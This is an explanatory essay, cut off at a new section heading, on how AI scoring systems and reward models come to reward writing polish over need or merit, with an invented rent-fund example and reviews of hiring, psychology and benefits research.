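# When AI Decisions Reward Presentation Instead of Need or Merit: How It Happens, How to Test for It and How to Reduce It

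## What it means for a decision system to score presentation

Organisations use software to rank job applicants, sort claims for benefits and grade written answers. Nearly all of these systems work from a document, so a score can depend on both the facts in the document and how well someone wrote them down. A system scores presentation when the wording, the layout or the completeness of a form changes the score even though the facts stay the same. Researchers have looked for this mostly in hiring tools and in language models that judge text, and much less often in the benefits systems that governments run.

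In an invented example, a city runs a small fund for tenants who are about to lose their homes, and Dana and Lee apply on the same morning. Each owes two months' rent and has one child and an eviction hearing in nine days, and they earn the same wage. Dana fills in every field on the form and writes a 220-word statement in clean, courteous English. Lee's statement is 40 words long, with three misspelled, and Lee leaves the field for "other household income" blank because there is none. A model gives Dana a score of 0.81 and Lee 0.64. The fund pays applicants in order of score, and the money runs out after Dana is paid but before Lee's turn.

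The fund exists to help the people who need it most, so need is the *target*, meaning what the decision should be based on. In hiring, the target is usually an applicant's ability to do the job, and for an answer to a factual question it is correctness. *Legibility* is how easily a decision-maker, human or machine, can read, parse and score a submission. Lee's form is less legible than Dana's. Its income box is empty, so a program may record the information as missing, while a caseworker who phoned Lee would write down zero.

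A *presentation feature* is a property of a submission's form rather than its substance, such as length, layout, fluency, tone or completeness of fields. *Polish* means the presentation features that make a text read as careful and professional, as Dana's statement does. A *proxy feature* is a measurable feature that a system scores in place of the target. Word count becomes one if the model adds points for long statements because they were approved more often in the past. Some proxy features do not involve presentation, such as a postcode used in place of need. A misspelling is a presentation feature even if the model gives it no weight.

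Completeness is harder to classify because an empty field can be a gap in substance or only a matter of form. If Lee had left out the hearing date, the form would lack a fact that bears directly on need. A lower score would then be understandable, though it would be better to ask Lee for the date. The blank income field leaves out no such fact. Someone therefore has to go through the fields one at a time and decide which ones matter to the substance.

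In a real file, Dana's higher score would not prove much about whether the model scores presentation. The longer statement might mention an illness that makes eviction more dangerous, and then the model would be responding to need. If we write the score as s(c, p), where c is the content of the submission and p is its presentation, the model scores presentation to the extent that s(c, p) changes when p changes and c stays fixed. If someone rewrote Lee's 40 words in Dana's style without adding facts, and the score rose from 0.64 to 0.80, that would be good evidence that the model scores presentation, provided that scoring the same form twice does not produce differences that large.

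A reader of the two forms can only infer how much effort went into each, and generative AI makes that inference harder. Lee may have spent three hours on those 40 words, typing on a phone in a second language, while Dana may have given a chatbot a few notes and pasted in the result. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (2026), a study of labels on short-form online content, defines perceived effort as a viewer's judgment of the time, energy and thought that went into something, independent of its objective quality.

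Signs of human labour can raise people's opinion of a work even when a machine made it. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 university students about creative works and found that videos of the process and records of time spent most influenced judgments of authenticity and value. These cues also improved opinions of AI-generated work. The survey is weak evidence about caseworkers because it asked a small group of students about art. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, addresses how much such signs are worth as evidence once they become easy to produce.

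### Three kinds of system

The fund's model could be a *classifier*. To build one, developers collect old applications and officials' decisions on them, then fit a function that predicts the decision from the application. Lee's 0.64 would then estimate the chance that past officials would have approved a form like Lee's. It would reflect Lee's need only as far as those officials judged need correctly.

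Or the fund could use a *language-model judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare texts written by people or AI systems. The fund would write an instruction ("rate the urgency of this applicant's need from 1 to 10"), paste in the statement and collect the number. A judge is easy to set up because the fund doesn't have to train a model on its own records. But this also means an auditor has no file of past decisions to inspect for the source of any weight on presentation, which would come from the model's general training and the wording of the prompt.

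A *reward model* does a less visible job. Developers show raters two responses to one prompt and record which one each rater chose; the two responses with their label make a *preference pair*. From many such pairs the reward model learns to output a single score, r, for any response. Developers then use the score to train another model or to select among its outputs. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison:

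P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. Suppose two answers are equally correct, but answer A has tidy headings and answer B is plain text. If r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 1.6, the difference is 0.4, and sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about six times in ten.

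Training uses the same formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. If raters choose the version with headings in 60 of every 100 such pairs, a reward model that can detect headings fits their choices best by scoring that version about 0.4 higher. The formula has one number per response and doesn't record why a rater chose it, so a preference for correct answers and a preference for headings go into the same score. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it, and a reward of 2.0 is meaningless without another response's score to compare it with.

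The language model that a housing fund prompts to judge Lee's form may well have been trained to score highly on a reward model, even though no fund would run a reward model on the form itself.

### The same habit in people

A classifier learns from decisions people made in the past, and people often labeled the preference pairs too. The way people respond to presentation can therefore affect what these systems learn. Psychologists have studied this response under two headings.

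The effort heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's quality by the work that seems to have gone into it. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) asked people to rate a poem, telling some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. Those told 18 hours rated the poem higher and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In a second experiment, people tended to prefer whichever of two abstract paintings they believed had taken longer. In a third, on medieval armour, the stated hours affected ratings more when the picture was blurred, which fits the idea that people rely on effort when they cannot see quality well.

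Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments and replicated the result for paintings but not the one for the poem. A revised second attempt at the poem experiment gave mixed results. This weakens the case for applying the effort heuristic to application forms, because the poem experiment was the one about text. The inference from effort to quality also depends on what people believe about the thing they are judging. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that it was highly malleable and changed with whether participants had in mind that good art takes effort or that it takes talent.

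The other heading is processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes something in. Fluent language usually makes text easier to read, but so do a clear font and dark ink. Schwarz and colleagues (2020) review research on how people use this ease as information when they judge truth, risk, trust and beauty. In an early experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones at chance level. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation.

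The effect may be even smaller. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments modelled on a 2008 study of colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but they did not judge them true more often. After pooling these results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

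An experiment on admissions comes closer to the case of Dana and Lee. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) gave 71 Stanford undergraduates one excerpt each from a personal statement for graduate study in English and asked whether they would admit the writer. Some read the original. Others read a version that replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the original averaged 0.67, the version with every third word replaced averaged −0.17, and the version with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

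The statistical evidence is weaker than Oppenheimer reports. He describes the difference among the three versions as significant at the 5% level, but the F statistic he gives, 2.46 on 2 and 70 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about .09. The simple correlation between wordiness and admission, −0.24, is significant at the 5% level. Oppenheimer also concedes that mechanical substitution may have caused words to be misused. To check this, another of the experiments replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, and readers then rated the author as more intelligent, 4.80 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale.

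Two further experiments kept the wording the same and changed how the text looked. A hard-to-read font lowered the author's rated intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04, a difference that is significant only on a one-tailed test. The result reversed when the page was faint because the printer was plainly low on toner. Among the 27 students who took part, the faint copy raised the author's rating by a full point. Oppenheimer proposes that readers who can see an irrelevant cause for their difficulty discount it, and then overcompensate. If so, telling human reviewers to ignore bad presentation could lead them to favor badly presented work, though a sample of 27 is weak support for the idea.

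Handwriting poses a simpler version of this problem for teachers. *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments* (Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues, 2012) describes a systematic bias in which highly legible handwriting earns better evaluations than less legible handwriting.

People can mistake a feeling of ease for quality, so they probably give some weight to presentation in the decisions and labels that machines later learn from. That weight probably varies a good deal from one task to another. A language model presumably has no such feeling, so the same mistake doesn't explain how a machine comes to reward polish.

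### Demographic bias and deception

Scoring presentation can produce demographic bias. People who write in a second language, who left school early or who have a disability that makes typing slow will tend to send in forms more like Lee's, so a model that marks down short, misspelled statements will also mark down these groups. Oppenheimer suggests, but did not test, that students who feel insecure because of a stereotype about their group might use longer words and lose marks for it.

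A system can still have one of these problems without the other, so evidence that it is free of one is not evidence about the other. Dana and Lee could be siblings, alike in every characteristic that a discrimination audit records, and Lee would still lose. A common audit changes the name on an application and leaves the rest of the text alone. A model that adds points for every extra sentence could pass that audit. Another model could treat polished and clumsy writing identically but give lower scores to certain names.

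Deception is a separate problem. If Dana had invented the eviction hearing, the model would have scored false content, and the fund could check the claim against court records. But everything on Dana's form is true, so checking it would not change the ranking. People commonly dress up their writing without lying. When Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Few people would call that fraud, and an applicant who asks a friend or a chatbot to tidy a letter has done even less. A system that can be swayed by presentation has a fault even if every applicant is honest.

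### The order of work

To find out whether a system scores presentation, an evaluator should first write down what the system is meant to assess, because that determines what counts as presentation. Fluent prose is a merit in an applicant for a copy-editing job, but it is irrelevant to whether a tenant needs help with rent. The evaluator should then trace whose decisions or preferences the model was trained to match, and which presentation features were associated with favoured outcomes. This history can suggest what to vary in a test and show that a concern is plausible, but only the test can show that the finished system's scores change when presentation alone changes.

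Correction comes last because deleting a feature before testing it can discard real information, such as the hearing date in a field that some applicants leave blank. The test then has to be repeated after the correction, since a model that no longer receives the word count can often recover most of that information from the number of sentences.

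## Deciding whether effort and polish are evidence in the case at hand

Once the target is written down, an evaluator has to decide which of four roles a presentation feature plays in judging it. The feature may be part of the target, as clean prose is for a copy-editor. It may be a *signal* of the target, which is indirect evidence of ability because able people find it easier to produce. It may be an aid to reading, like clear dates in a work history, which helps the reader find the facts but deserves no credit of its own. Or it may be irrelevant, as a courteous tone is to whether a tenant can pay the rent.

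A feature's role can change with time: a tailored cover letter meant more when somebody had to sit down and write it.

### Telling the four roles apart

The easiest features to recognise are those that are part of the target. An employer who already knew exactly how well an applicant writes code would have no reason to look at the commas in the cover letter, but punctuation is part of a copy-editor's job. If a feature is part of the target, the organisation should score it under the conditions of the job. A copy-editor who will use AI tools at work can reasonably use them in the test, while one whose job is to correct the tools' mistakes should work without them.

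The other three roles lead to different predictions about what happens if a random half of the applicants get free help with presentation. The two results that matter are which applicants gain from the help and how the people chosen only because of it turn out, compared with unaided applicants whose submissions looked just as good.

| Role of the feature | Who gains from the help | How the extra people chosen turn out |
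|---|---|---|
| Signal of the target | Strong and weak applicants alike | Worse than unaided applicants who looked as good |
| Aid to reading | Mainly strong applicants, whose facts now come across | About as well |
| Irrelevant | Strong and weak alike if the feature sways the reader, otherwise nobody | About as well |

A signal stops being informative when a tool lets weak applicants send what only strong ones used to send. An irrelevant feature never carried information about the target, so no information is lost when a tool supplies it. For a decision about need, "turning out well" means that a careful check, such as a long phone call from a caseworker, confirms the need.

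The last two rows differ only in who gains. A study that records whether employers were satisfied, but not which applicants benefited, can provide evidence that a feature is not a signal, though it cannot show whether the feature makes the text easier to read or sways people for no good reason.

Few organisations will run such an experiment. The next best evidence comes from the arrival of a new writing tool, which changes how much effort polish takes for many applicants at once. Ordinary records are weaker evidence because they show outcomes only for the people the organisation chose. Somebody who got a job in spite of a poor letter probably had other strengths, so letters look less informative than they are. If nobody can show that a feature predicts the target, it should get no weight, because using it certainly harms applicants like Lee and may not improve decisions.

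### Writing help that left employers no less satisfied

In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) ran an experiment of this kind on a large online labour market in June and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They wanted to separate what they call the clarity view, that good writing makes an applicant's abilities easier to see, from the signaling view, that good writing is itself a sign of ability. A random half of new jobseekers, when filling in the profile that serves as their resume, saw a tool that underlined likely errors and suggested corrections but did not write text for them.

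The experiment included 480,948 people. Fewer than half finished a profile, and the main analysis covers the 194,700 whose profile contained text and passed the platform's checks. Resumes in the group with the tool had 5% fewer errors. In their first month, 3.34% of the group with the tool found work, compared with 3.09% of the comparison group, a relative increase of 8%. The two groups sent about the same number of applications and asked for about the same pay, so the difference came from how employers responded.

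If good writing had been a signal of ability, employers should have regretted some of these hires. Their private ratings averaged 8.63 out of 10 for the comparison group and 8.56 for the group with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rehired workers from both groups at about the same rate. Wiles and colleagues therefore favour the clarity view.

The evidence against a signal is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. Most people who found work with the tool would have found it anyway, and their ratings dilute any disappointment over the extra hires. If the tool raises hiring by a proportion τ, the average rating of the extra hires is

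r(extra) = [r(tool) × (1 + τ) − r(comparison)] / τ

Wiles and colleagues give this formula. With their averages, it comes to (8.556 × 1.08 − 8.633) / 0.08, or about 7.6, a full point below the comparison group. The estimate is very imprecise. They calculate that it would be surprising if the extra hires were one standard deviation (2.4 points) worse, but the hires could still have been moderately worse.

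The ratings also don't settle whether polish helped employers to read the résumés or merely swayed them. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that employers might be wrong to treat writing as informative. One result favours the view that polish helped them to read. Workers with the tool who found hourly jobs earned $19.01 an hour, against $17.25 in the comparison group, although the two groups had asked for similar pay. Employers seem to have picked more of the expensive applicants, as one would expect if the tool helped able people show their ability. That comparison rests on 3,305 jobs and has a p-value of about .05. The abstract of the journal version of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* takes a middle position, in which writing is an imperfect signal of ability and clearer writing also helps employers to judge that ability.

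A screener for jobs that involve no writing has little reason to award points for correct grammar, whether polish makes an application easier to read or is irrelevant. If polish does make applications easier to read, it is also worth offering every applicant a spelling checker. Writing jobs may be different, but the experiment produced too few hires in them to tell.

### Effort as a signal of ability

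The case for rewarding effort goes back to the economist Michael Spence. He argued in 1973 that an act that takes time or money can be good evidence of ability even if it is useless in itself, provided that able people can do it with less. Suppose a tailored proposal raises a freelancer's expected earnings by $5. Writing one takes $3 worth of an able programmer's time and $8 worth of a weak programmer's. Only the able programmer gains by writing one, so an employer is right to favour tailored proposals.

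The employer learns from tailoring only if the reward lies between the two programmers' costs. If the reward rises to $10, both tailor their proposals and the employer learns nothing. The same happens if a chatbot cuts both costs to 10 cents. If tailoring costs everyone $3, it shows only that people want the job. If it costs able people more, perhaps because they are busier, an employer who rewards it will choose the wrong people.

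In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for Spence's pattern on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a written proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the writer understood the goal of the task, and these counted double. The four generic criteria were relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. They measured effort by the time between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT was released.

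In that period, scoring one standard deviation higher on this scale raised a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was about $149. The same freelancer scored higher on proposals that took longer, and freelancers whose winning proposals scored well were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement in score was worth only about a $15 lower bid, and scores no longer predicted ratings. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

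Employers valued tailoring much more than general polish. Before ChatGPT, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring alone was worth about $27 to them, while the same increase in general polish was worth between $4 and $7. Galdin and Silbert describe the effect of polish as statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the two estimates in their appendix are about four and seven times their standard errors, so the effect looks small but real.

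Tailoring is partly substantive, since a proposal that explains how to fix the employer's problem contains information about the job. But it seems to have worked mainly as a sign of effort. Once Galdin and Silbert adjust for effort, the proposal's score adds little to predicting a good rating.

The figures on who loses come from a simulation, unlike the earlier figures, which are estimates from real applications and hiring decisions. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, assuming that effort comes more easily to able freelancers, and inferred freelancers' abilities from their prices and effort. When they removed all written signals from the model, freelancers in the top fifth for ability got work 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth got work 14% more often. Able freelancers in the model also tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when employers have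 to rely more on price.

Nobody has observed this shift in who gets work. The model assumes that effort comes more easily to able people, and a sceptic would want that tested. It also removes the signal completely, whereas employers in 2024 still valued a better proposal at about $15. The 19% is best read as an estimate of what would happen if proposals became worthless as evidence and nothing else changed.

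Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. The tool drafted a tailored cover letter at one click, but only for freelancers on certain paid plans. Cui and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in outcomes for people with access to the change for people without it. This method assumes that the two groups' outcomes would otherwise have changed in parallel. They measured tailoring more simply than Galdin and Silbert did, by keyword overlap between the letter and the job post.

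Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, with the largest gains among freelancers who had tailored least before. It also raised the chance of an employer getting in touch by 0.43 percentage points, from about 7%. Cui and colleagues describe this second effect as significant at the 10% but not the 5% level, and it faded after two months.

The effect on the market as a whole was larger. Across 5.5 million bids, tailoring's association with hearing from the employer fell by 51% after the launch, and its association with a job offer fell by 79%. Freelancers had used the tool for only about 17% of bids, but employers could not see which ones, so they had reason to discount every well-tailored letter, including those that people had written themselves. The association between a freelancer's review ranking and hearing from the employer rose by about 5%, which puts newcomers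 without reviews at a disadvantage. These figures compare bids before and after the launch, with no control group. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the site's tool may not account for the whole change.

Effort may still be evidence when an AI writes the draft. Cui and colleagues found that freelancers' AI-drafted letters were more likely to win an offer when the freelancers had spent longer editing them. One standard deviation more editing time was associated with an offer rate 0.31 percentage points higher, a difference of about half the average rate for such bids. The editing may have improved the letters, or people may edit more when a job suits them.

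AI can also improve a letter without improving the applicant's chances. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments with cover letters, in which language models helped weaker applicants most. According to the paper, the better letters brought no more interview invitations, because the gains came mostly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned about the use of language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

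These findings are compatible with those of Wiles and colleagues because the tools did different things. The 2021 spelling tool corrected how jobseekers expressed the facts but left them to supply those facts. The 2023 tool supplied the tailoring, which employers on Freelancer.com had been using as evidence. An organisation that has favoured tailored letters should therefore check whether they still predict good work from its own recruits. The employers in these studies were people, so AI resume screeners need to be tested separately.

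### When AI help makes screening less accurate, and when more

AI writing does not always destroy information. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, explain why with a small model in which the quality of a pitch, s, is the sum of four things:

s = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The boost is the amount by which AI improves this particular person's pitch, and it drops out when AI is unavailable. Evaluators know whether applicants have AI, but not how much it helped any one of them. They care only about expertise, which they have to estimate from s. The average squared error of their estimate is

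average error = (1 − ρ²) × Var(expertise)

where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. Everyone in the model chooses the same effort, so effort raises all pitches equally and has no bearing on the correlation.

Let expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the variance of pitches is 2 and their covariance with expertise is 1, so ρ² = 1/2 and the average error is 0.50. With AI, let v be the variance of the boost and c its covariance with expertise, which is positive if AI helps experts more than non-experts. Then

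ρ² = (1 + c)² / (2 + v + 2c)

With v = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Case | c | Variance of pitches | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI helps non-experts more | −0.2 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| AI boost unrelated to expertise | 0 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| AI helps experts more | +0.6 | 3.7 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

In this example, AI improves accuracy only if c is above about 0.21. A boost unrelated to expertise reduces accuracy because it varies from person to person in ways evaluators cannot see. If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, v and c would both be zero and accuracy would not change, because evaluators could raise their threshold by that amount.

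Applications can still vary when they have lost information about the applicants. When c is −0.2, pitches vary slightly more than they did without AI but are much worse evidence of expertise. Similarly, on Freelancer.com, proposal scores became more spread out after ChatGPT's release, while employers relied on them less.

To measure c, Cowgill and colleagues recruited 343 people to write job applications or business pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to rewrite their work. Then 801 evaluators with experience in the field made 6,440 judgments of how likely a writer was to be an expert. The evaluators knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT's help.

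*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports a 4% to 9% increase in screening errors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lower figure measures how uncertain the evaluators were, and the upper one is the change in the logarithm of the squared error, which gives extra weight to judgments that were nearly right. Across the whole sample, c was slightly negative, at −0.012 (p = .07), so ChatGPT seems to have helped non-experts a little more than experts.

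The plain average of the squared error barely changed, from 0.304 to 0.307. When ChatGPT was available, evaluators gave more cautious answers, so fewer of their judgments were almost exactly right and fewer were badly wrong. They were not good at the task even without ChatGPT, since answering "50%" every time would have given an error of 0.25.

For writers from non-English-speaking countries, such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea, c was +0.056, and ChatGPT made the evaluators more accurate. On the logarithmic measure, squared error fell by about 16% for these writers and rose by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know a field also know its English vocabulary, and can use it to steer ChatGPT even if their general English is weak. On the other measure, evaluators' uncertainty, the two groups did not differ significantly, so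 the gain in accuracy needs confirming. The gain is still a reason to hesitate before penalising all AI help, because a penalty could hide the expertise of people who write in a second language.

An organisation can copy this design on a small scale. It could ask current staff, whose ability it already knows, to write one application with AI and one without, and see whether AI improves the applications of the stronger or the weaker staff more.

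### The burden of applying as a test of need

In 1982, Nichols and Zeckhauser made a similar case for effort as evidence of need. They argued that a tiresome application can steer help towards the right people. Suppose a claim takes ten hours and is worth $200. Someone who could earn $30 an hour would give up $300 by applying and won't bother, but someone who could earn only $8 an hour would give up $80 and will apply. In their model, the gain from better targeting outweighs the applicants' wasted time. This is Spence's reasoning with need in place of ability, and it holds only if the people the programme is meant to help give up less by applying than others do.

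That condition can fail. In an appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li show that the same economic model can give the opposite result if applying is harder for people of low ability, as it may be when the burden is mental effort. If the form in the example instead takes a confident reader two hours and a struggling reader thirty, the confident reader, who could earn $30 an hour, gives up $60 and applies, while the struggling reader, who could earn $8 an hour, gives up $240 and does not.

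In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of US Social Security Administration field offices, where staff had helped people file disability claims. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%. If losing this help had mainly put off people who did not qualify, the number of recipients should have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications.

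Suppose an area had 100 applicants, of whom 50 qualified. The two percentages imply 90 applicants and 42 awards after the closing. If everyone who still applied got the same decision as before, eight of the ten people who stopped applying would have qualified, compared with half of all applicants before the closing. Equitable Growth's *Who loses disability insurance when it’s harder to apply?*, a commentary on an earlier draft, also concludes that the people who stopped applying were more likely than others to have been accepted.

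Another possible explanation is that some people applied without the office's help, sent in a weaker file and were refused although they qualified. From the two percentages alone, we cannot tell these people apart from those who gave up. The difference matters for the question of presentation because the people who applied were refused over how well they had put their claims together.

The details only weakly support Nichols and Zeckhauser. The largest falls were among people with moderately severe conditions rather than the most severely ill. But the falls were also largest among people with little education, as one would expect if they find forms harder. Deshpande and Li found that crowding at neighbouring offices mattered more than travel or a lack of information. Crowding could mean longer waits or less help for each person, so this does not show whether time or difficulty kept people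 away. Deshpande and Li also judged targeting by the programme's current eligibility standards, which may not match need exactly.

The study of disability claims is a good reason not to treat a completed form as proof of greater need, whether a person is applying for the first time or risks losing a benefit over missing paperwork. But one study cannot show that every burden works this way. A long queue for a small payment, for example, might deter mainly people who can do without it.

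People in worse trouble probably find the rent fund's form harder to fill in, since illness, an approaching eviction and weak English all make forms harder. The effort Dana and Lee put into their statements is therefore probably not evidence of need. Clear facts still help the reader, so the fund should ask for the hearing date in a separate field and give no credit for the prose around it.

The fund could check this by having caseworkers phone a random sample of applicants and judge their need without seeing the forms, then comparing those judgments with the length and polish of the statements. The sample should include people who started the form but never sent it, because they aren't among the completed applications.

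## Tracing how a model learns to score presentation

Developers rarely tell a model to reward polished writing. A trained model may do so anyway because polish was correlated with merit in the training cases, because the people who labelled those cases favoured polish, or because the labels recorded something other than the need or merit they were meant to capture. If an organisation prompts an existing language model instead of training its own, the model can already have this preference from earlier training. Several of these causes can operate at once, and the weight on polish looks the same whichever produced it.

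### Polish that goes with merit in the old cases

Suppose an employer trains a model on old applications and knows how good each applicant turned out to be, which we'll call merit, M. Merit and polish, P, are both scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The substantive evidence in an application, E, is merit plus noise. The noise has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to merit and polish.

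The best linear predictor is the score aE + bP whose weights make the average squared difference from merit as small as possible. Those weights solve two equations:

a × Var(E) + b × Cov(E, P) = Cov(E, M)

a × Cov(E, P) + b × Var(P) = Cov(P, M)

With these numbers the equations are 2a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.5a + b = 0.5, so a is 0.43 and b is 0.29. Using polish improves the predictions on this data. The average squared error is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best model that ignores polish and 1.00 for giving everyone the average score.

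If the noise in the evidence has a variance of 3, Var(E) rises to 4 and the weights become 0.20 on evidence and 0.40 on polish. Polish gains weight, even though it is no more informative than before, because the other evidence is now a less reliable measure of merit. If the evidence had no noise, polish would get no weight. A developer who leaves an informative test score out of the file may therefore unintentionally increase the weight on polish.

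Now suppose that AI writing help arrives after training and drives the correlation between polish and merit to zero. Polish still varies as much as before, and the model keeps its old weights. If v is the variance of the noise, the average squared error becomes

(1 − a)² + a²v + b²

| Noise in the evidence | Weight on evidence | Weight on polish | Error before AI help | Error after AI help | Error if the model ignores polish |
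|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Variance 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

In both cases, the model starts out more accurate than one that ignores polish and ends up less accurate. With the noisier evidence, it ends up hardly better than giving everyone the same score. A developer can't detect this problem in the old data, because polish still goes with merit there. Testing the model on a random fifth of the old applications, set aside for that purpose, will still show an error of about 0.43 or 0.60. The harm comes from differences in polish that no longer indicate merit. If AI gave every applicant average polish, the error in the first row would rise only to 0.51.

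The correlation of 0.5 is close to a real estimate. For coding jobs on Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between a proposal's score and the freelancer's ability, although the score mostly measures tailoring rather than general polish. Employers there adjusted quickly to AI writing. In a November 2026 revision of their study, Cui and colleagues report that the link between tailoring and hearing from an employer weakened within a month of the AI tool's launch, and that it weakened more among experienced employers. The correlation between tailoring and job offers became negative. A model trained on the earlier decisions would have kept favoring tailored proposals until someone retrained it.

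Machine-learning researchers call the general problem shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails under changed conditions. In a toy example, the researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, but nobody could notice this until the researchers moved the objects. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the scan, and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

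Geirhos and colleagues warn that collecting more data of the same kind does not remove shortcuts. Neural networks may also rely on an easy feature more than the regression would, since training can settle on any feature that is enough to separate the cases. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) presents a proof of this kind for one simple problem, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) applies the idea to reward models.

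### Labelers who favoured polish

Employers often have no measure of merit, so they train models on reviewers' scores instead. Suppose the reviewers judge merit correctly but add 0.3 times polish to each score. The best predictor of their scores is the old predictor plus 0.3P, so the weight on evidence stays at 0.43 and the weight on polish rises from 0.29 to 0.59.

This model fits the reviewers' scores with an error of 0.43, the same error the earlier model had when fitting merit, so its accuracy doesn't reveal a problem. Measured against merit, its error is 0.52, compared with 0.51 for a model trained on the same scores without polish as an input. Including polish now makes predictions of merit slightly worse, even before AI changes anything.

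Annotators sometimes favour polish because their instructions require it. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a set of human preferences between AI responses, told annotators to prefer better formatting even when the prompt had not asked for any, and also to rate correct answers higher.

Presentation can also hide mistakes from labelers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used hidden instructions to make AI models write more or less assertively, and had separate groups of people rate the quality of the text and mark its errors. Labelers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive, so their labels can reward a confident tone even if they were trying to judge only the facts.

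Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, traced biased labels through a model by adding the bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with an admissions score from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount, then trained models on the altered scores. The models received numerical summaries (embeddings) of the essays, letters, résumés and transcripts, with no field for gender. To measure the bias, the researchers used language models to rewrite each application so that it presented the applicant as a man or as a woman. Their theory predicts the average gap between the two versions:

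gap = gap with unaltered scores + 2b × 0.912

The 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changes the gender that the embeddings imply. An advantage of b = 1 therefore adds about 1.8 points to the gap. The measured gaps matched the formula almost perfectly, and at b = 2.5 the top fifth of applicants included almost no women.

A model could pick up reviewers' taste for polish in the same way, although this bias was artificial and gender is not a presentation feature. Leaving out the gender field did not help. Even with names, pronouns and similar cues removed, a model given one man's application and one woman's could tell which was which 81% of the time. The fluency of an essay is probably at least as hard to remove. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) likewise reports that biased labels did more harm in data sets with strong proxies for group membership.

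A model's weight on polish doesn't prove that its labelers were biased. Isley and colleagues found that, with unaltered scores, their model favoured the versions presenting women by 0.67 points. This bias almost disappeared when it was given better information about past academic performance, which suggests that the model had been using gender cues in place of missing evidence, much as a model uses polish when the evidence is noisy. The researchers suggest that something similar could explain why Amazon's abandoned hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

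### Labels that record something else

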